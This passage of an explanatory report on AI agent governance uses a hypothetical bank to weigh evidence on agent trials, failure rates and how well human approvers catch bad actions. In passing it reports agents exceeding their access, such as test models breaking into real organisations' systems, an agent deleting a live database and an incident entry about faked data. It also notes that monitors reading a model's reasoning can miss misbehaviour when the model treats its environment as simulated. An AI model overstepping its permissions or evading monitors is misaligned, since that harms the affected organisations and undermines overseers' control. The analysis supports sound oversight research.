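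Lemkin and Crane learned about the damage quickly because they lost their own data. Anthropic took months to discover its incidents. It started looking in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

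Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although the partner had built the tests. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A group of AI safety experts ran what they thought was a closed test and took months to discover that it was affecting strangers, so a bank's marketing department is unlikely to notice sooner without some technical help.

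### A shop with small stakes

Anthropic's Project Vend was a deliberately low-stakes trial. In its first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, but its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler.

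The agent lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A company could learn a lot from these mistakes, and they cost little money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools improved results in the second phase, when the shop expanded to New York and London and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two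 agents also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the future price of onions, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958, but an employee warned them.

Throughout the trial, Anthropic did not let the agent pay for purchases itself, so the agent had to check with a person before buying anything. The models, tools and locations changed so often that Anthropic found no clear boundary between the two phases. A manager who looked only at the shop's profits would have seen steady improvement and might well have removed the limit on payments, even though the agents were still easy to fool.

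The invented bank could likewise decide at stage 1 that the agent will never influence lending or recruitment, and keep that limit while everything else changes. Staff would then have one fixed boundary to watch instead of judging the importance of every new tool. Project Vend is a favourable test of this idea, though, because the purpose of the project was to watch the agent, while the bank's marketing staff have other work to do.

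### Sudden and gradual crossings

A trial can become high-risk suddenly, when unexpected access or a misconfiguration gives it real effects, as happened with Replit, PocketOS and Anthropic's tests. It can also become high-risk gradually, as people approve a series of changes that each seem minor. Saxena's payment agents gained the powers of a high-risk system this way over eighteen months, and the IRS system also moved gradually, from research to live audits.

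A gate would have done little to stop the sudden crossings, because nobody asked to move to a new stage. The bank could have the same problem at stage 1. If the agent that drafts emails can read a file with the mailing system's password, it may be able to email 2 million customers, even though it is approved only to write drafts. The bank can prevent this by keeping live passwords out of the test system and giving the agent access that works for only one task.

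A runtime check would also help if it tests the right fact. Software that checked whether a volume held live data could have blocked the deletion at PocketOS. A check that relies on the agent's own view of its surroundings can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that concerned it most, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably in its tests.

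When a trial becomes high-risk through a series of approved extensions, the agent's actions may all be within its permissions, so a runtime check has nothing to block. Expiry dates and re-approval triggers are more useful because they make someone compare the agent's current work with what was originally approved. The IRS case suggests that this person should not be the system's owner, who may sincerely believe that the purpose hasn't changed.

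Sudden crossings are much better documented than gradual ones because they happen at a known time, leave logs and often have a victim who complains. The evidence for gradual crossings consists mainly of Saxena's unnamed institutions, one disputed entry in a tax agency's inventory and APRA's general observations. Gradual crossings aren't necessarily rarer, since they may cause no outage or complaint and so go unreported.

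### Why famous failures give no failure rate

Researchers can't calculate how often trials fail from press coverage, because it doesn't show the total number of failures or the number of trials. Suppose the press reports ten serious failures and only one failure in 20 becomes public, so that there were 200 in total. The failure rate would be 2% if organisations ran 10,000 trials, but 0.02% if they ran a million.

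The press also favours dramatic stories. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI, helped by the nine-second deletion and the agent's written confession. A trial that grew slowly and was shut down in time would attract little attention. Collections of incidents inherit these biases and can add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes permanent data loss, although Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data.

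Anthropic's first search comes closer to a real failure rate because it covered uneventful runs as well as harmful ones, and a rate requires both. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. We can infer almost nothing about marketing agents from that figure, because it comes from one company's hacking exercises, in which the models were told to attack targets.

Even an accurate failure rate would not show whether organisations notice when a trial has become high-risk. A bank might miss the transition and suffer no harm, or recognise it immediately and still make a bad decision. Researchers would have to measure recognition separately.

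### The data that would settle the question

A convincing study would choose its trials before anyone knew how they would turn out. It could work like this:

1. Each organisation registers every agent trial at the start and keeps a dated log of the agent's permissions, purposes, users, model and human approvals.
2. The researchers define a high-risk crossing in advance, for example when an agent first influences lending or recruitment, or gains write access to live customer data.
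3. Independent assessors use the logs to date each crossing, without seeing how the organisation classified the agent.
4. The researchers compare those dates with the dates on which the organisation recorded the change and made a new decision about it.

The study would measure how often organisations noticed that a trial had become high-risk, and how long they took to notice. It would have to be large. If one trial in ten becomes high-risk, 400 trials would include about 40 such cases, and an estimate that half of them went unnoticed would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With 4,000 trials, the margin would fall to about five points.

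The same study could compare the views directly by randomly assigning some trials to ordinary gates and others to gates plus software that alerts a reviewer whenever an agent's access or purpose changes. If the bank noticed equally often in both groups that a trial had become high-risk, it could save the cost of the alerts. If it noticed far more often with the alerts, relying on staff to request approval would look like a mistake. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, because reviewers who receive 50 pointless alerts a day will soon ignore them.

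Some of the necessary data already exists. GAO could compare the date an IRS system started with the date it entered the inventory, and could do the same for changes of purpose if staff recorded them. Researchers could follow the public federal inventories from year to year to see whether agencies reconsider a system's label when the system moves from pilot to operation. But agencies may leave sensitive uses and some research out of the public inventories. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses, while its internal inventory had 107.

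Private companies have little reason to publish records of trials that became high-risk without their noticing. A regulator may therefore have to collect these records in confidence and release only the totals. APRA is well placed to do this because it already expects banks to keep an inventory of their AI uses and to monitor them throughout their working life.

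## Does human approval still work when agents act at scale?

Even if the bank noticed every transition on the day it happened, it would still rely on people to judge what the agent does. All the views on governance depend on that judgment. A gate works only if the risk manager can understand the evidence and refuse approval. EU law will require the bank to assign competent people with real authority to oversee its credit agent. Anyone who blames an approver for a bad offer assumes that the approver could have stopped it. Even when rules are enforced automatically, a person must decide the cases they can't settle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

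Lawmakers foresaw one weakness of human approval, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of this tendency. Awareness may not help much, because people who miss errors often feel sure of themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found the mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that didn't, while remaining highly confident.

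### How often reviewers catch a bad action

The most discouraging result on human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked for approval before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

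Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But every tester saw a planted error, so the misses could be counted, which isn't possible with most data on approvals. Human review also added little to the automated check. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the planted errors, against 89.0% for the check alone.

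Reviewers did better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

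Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that were often harmful only because of an earlier step. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it. The 80 participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt summarised the combined effect of the steps. The bank's agent could cause the same problem by saving a list of customers in arrears as "spring audience" and then asking to email the spring audience.

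Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no consistent difference. The bank's reviewers may likewise notice a mistyped interest rate but miss an offer that breaks a lending rule.

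None of these experiments isolates automation bias in its strict sense. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes measuring it by how often a wrong output overturns a person's correct first judgement. People who approve an agent's requests usually make no first judgement, so their mistaken approvals may come from inattention rather than automation bias.

Some studies of automation bias itself are more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept wrong advice. A review of research on explainable AI, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic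 tasks, so experienced bank staff might do better than paid testers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so the bank can't assume its staff will catch errors at the rate measured in someone else's experiment.

### What people do with their own agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and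 stepping in rather than approving each step.

That is plausible, but the data can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. New users started with manual approval because it was the default, not necessarily because they preferred it. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and adds that people can test software before they release it. A bank can't run an email in the same way to check whether it misleads customers.

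Independent data match Anthropic's only in part. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions by real users, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and it stopped to ask them something in about 3%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that on the most complex tasks the agent asked more than twice as often as people interrupted. When corrections made after the agent finished are also counted, users in *SWE-chat* objected to about half of its work, so interruptions alone understate how closely people supervise it.

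People seem to review individual actions much less carefully than plans. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Part of the gap exists because most single commands are harmless, but a plan also gives a person more to disagree with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files.

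In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. It says it will email the administrators of large organisations before their default changes. If the bank's agent ran on such a product, the change could remove human approval unless the administrator recognised that the email should trigger re-approval.

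### Reviewing 4,000 actions a day

Suppose the bank's agent takes 4,000 actions a day, such as launching mailings, changing budgets and editing offers, and staff spend 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals take 33 hours a day, which is more than four people's full-time work. If 1% of the actions are wrong, there are 40 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 70% of them stop 28 and let 12 through.

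Thirty seconds per decision is realistic, since the median in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues was 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of the agent's steps. The 70% figure looks optimistic, as the table shows.

| Share of errors caught | Source of the figure | Errors that pass each day, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | Beck and colleagues, misspelt numbers | 7 |
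| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, summary of effects | 10 |
| 70% | Assumption for the bank | 12 |
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | 16 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 22 |
| 31% | Beck and colleagues, errors about rules | 28 |
| 14% | Anthropic, dangerous commands | 35 |

The bank will probably fall in the lower half of the table. Because 99 in 100 of its requests are fine, its reviewers have less reason to keep looking than reviewers who often find errors. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, as were 7 of Yan's 18 actions.

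Participants also refused 14% of legitimate requests, even with the summary of effects. At that rate, the bank's staff would block about 560 correct actions a day to stop 30 wrong ones. They would probably refuse fewer once they learned that nearly all requests were legitimate, but they might then miss more errors.

Alternatively, the bank could check a random sample of actions after the agent has taken them. If 1% of actions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The audit takes two and a half hours and has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the auditor misses 30% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 88%, and the bank needs to check about 430 actions to get back to 95%.

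On average, the sample of 300 contains three of the day's 40 errors. Nobody examines the other 37, and all 40 have already taken effect. The bank can learn from an audit how well the agent is working, but the audit protects customers only if the bank then corrects the errors or changes the agent.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a step in an agent's work at which it must wait for human approval. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 daily actions are costly or irreversible, and an error in one of them costs €5,000. An error in any other action costs €20. If 1% of each kind are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, the average day looks like this:

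| Design | Staff time | Costly errors | Minor errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 33 hours | 0.6 | 11.4 | €3,228 |
| Approve only the 200 costly or irreversible actions | 1.7 hours | 0.6 | 38 | €3,760 |
| Audit 300 actions afterwards | 2.5 hours | 2 | 38 | €10,760, before any corrections |

Approving everything takes almost 32 more hours than selective approval and saves €532, or about €17 for each extra hour. The bank could instead give reviewers five minutes for each of the 200 important actions, which would take half as long as approving everything.

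Selective approval fails when the bank misjudges which actions are important. Nobody would review the personnel department's €200 transfers between job adverts, because each looks minor and easy to reverse. An auditor who adds up a month of them can find that hardly any women saw the vacancy. The bank therefore needs to require approval for the actions it considers important and audit the rest, examining totals as well as single actions.

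Singapore's guidance supports selective approval. IMDA recommends human approval checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions. A budget transfer twice the usual size would count as atypical. The guidance also lets users add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible and gave emailing a customer as an example, but a marketing agent may do little besides send such messages. If the bank's agent tailors 200,000 offers a day, approving each one in 30 seconds would take 1,667 hours of staff time a day. The bank has to have staff approve the templates, the rules for choosing recipients and a sample of finished messages before the mailing starts.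 This is closer to reviewing a plan, which people seem to do more critically than approving individual actions.

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Requiring one for both matters because approving would be easier if the bank asked staff for reasons only when they refused. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they also had to enter the correct value.

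### What a low override rate means

To check whether oversight still works, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, or it may mean that the agent performs well and reviewers have little to reject.

Suppose one agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and its attentive reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so they override 0.7% of its actions. Another agent gets 7% wrong and its inattentive reviewers catch 10%, so they also override 0.7%. If each agent takes 4,000 actions a day, the first agent's reviewers miss 12 errors a day and the second's miss 252.

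Response times help identify poor reviews only in extreme cases. Nobody can assess an offer in one second, but participants in a study by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they judged it correctly or not.

The bank can tell the two cases apart by planting bad requests in the queue, set up to have no effect if someone approves them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their catch rate is about 70%. Dividing the 0.7% override rate by 70% gives an agent error rate of about 1%. If they catch only 5 of 50, the same calculation gives 7%. This assumes that all the overrides were justified, so someone should check a few of them.

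If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors, the margin of error on that rate is about 13 percentage points with fifty planted errors and about 28 with ten. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the bank fears, because reviewers who catch every mistyped rate may still miss most offers that break a lending rule. The bank should tell its staff that it plants errors, but not when, because this is fair to them and gives them a reason to stay alert.

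### Better tools or fading attention

Optimists expect review to improve as people get better tools. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the approval rate for unsafe requests fell from 55% to 32.5% when reviewers saw a full log, and to 24.2% when they saw the summary. The further drop with the summary could be due to chance, but the summary contained the same facts as the log and took less time to read.

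*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that reports a command's actual effects to the approver. In one case, the user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the report showed the damage. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. The approver in those tests appears to have been an AI model, but a person would benefit even more from the shorter report.

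Software can also get better at choosing which cases to send to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with two almost equally accurate systems. To reach a set level of reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other needed 29.6%. For the bank, that difference would mean 384 fewer reviews a day.

Review tools can make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

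Fewer requests may not make people more careful either. Yan let 35 participants set standing rules for the agent, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Most chose rules that told the agent to ask first, and when it asked about overreach, they approved 67% of the requests. Participants who had to approve every action approved only 40% of such requests. The groups were not fully comparable, because Yan recruited some extra people only for the rules group and their rules determined which requests they saw. But the result gives a bank reason to doubt that people will review requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them.

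Human approval is likely to become a weaker check, mainly because agents are becoming more reliable. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described becoming "mindless" after learning that the system did a good job. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action sees an error about every 50 minutes if the agent errs 1% of the time, but only about one per working day if it errs 0.1% of the time. Approvals then become weak evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so an agent shouldn't treat a hundred quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

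Customers may be no worse off when reviewers become less attentive, if the agent also makes fewer errors. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 10%. About seven errors a day now reach customers instead of 12. But the reviewers together spend 33 hours a day catching, on average, less than one error. Unless the remaining errors are much more serious, the bank would do better to have most of the reviewers check costly actions, run audits and test the agent instead.

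Anthropic argues on similar grounds that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence mostly supports this position. Most of that evidence comes from artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes is true of the whole field. The bank could learn more by planting errors in its own queue.

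### When an approver can fairly be held accountable

An approver can fairly be held accountable for a decision if they had enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it and real power to refuse. If any of these is missing, the approver risks becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The manager at stage 2 has an hour for 5,000 emails, which is too little time. Even a manager with plenty of time lacks information if the request includes only the label "spring audience" and not the fact that everyone on the list is in arrears. Competence depends on the decision, so someone who can judge an advert may be unable to judge a loan. X0PA, a recruitment software company, told IMDA that it trains users to recognise where its agents tend to fail, such as on unusual career paths. The bank could do the same with joint accounts, which its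 agent has misquoted before.

An approver has the power to refuse when a refusal stops the action, but some products offer no chance to refuse once work has begun. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that two browser agents gave users no way to take part while a task was running. Bonuses can also weaken an approver's power, as they can an owner's.

When a condition is missing, the person who designed the review should answer for the result. At stage 2, that is whoever gave the manager an hour to review 5,000 emails. The manager still has a duty to report the problem. If they knew they couldn't read the emails and kept signing without telling anyone, they should answer for their silence, though not for every mistake in the emails.

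Even an approver who has all four will miss some errors. If the bank relies on reviewers who catch 70%, it knows that about 12 errors a day will get through, and disciplining someone for each one would be unfair. It is fairer to compare the approver's results on planted errors with those of colleagues who had the same training, time and information. An approver who catches 10% when those colleagues catch 70% has to explain the gap, but if they all catch 10%, whoever designed the review has to explain the result.
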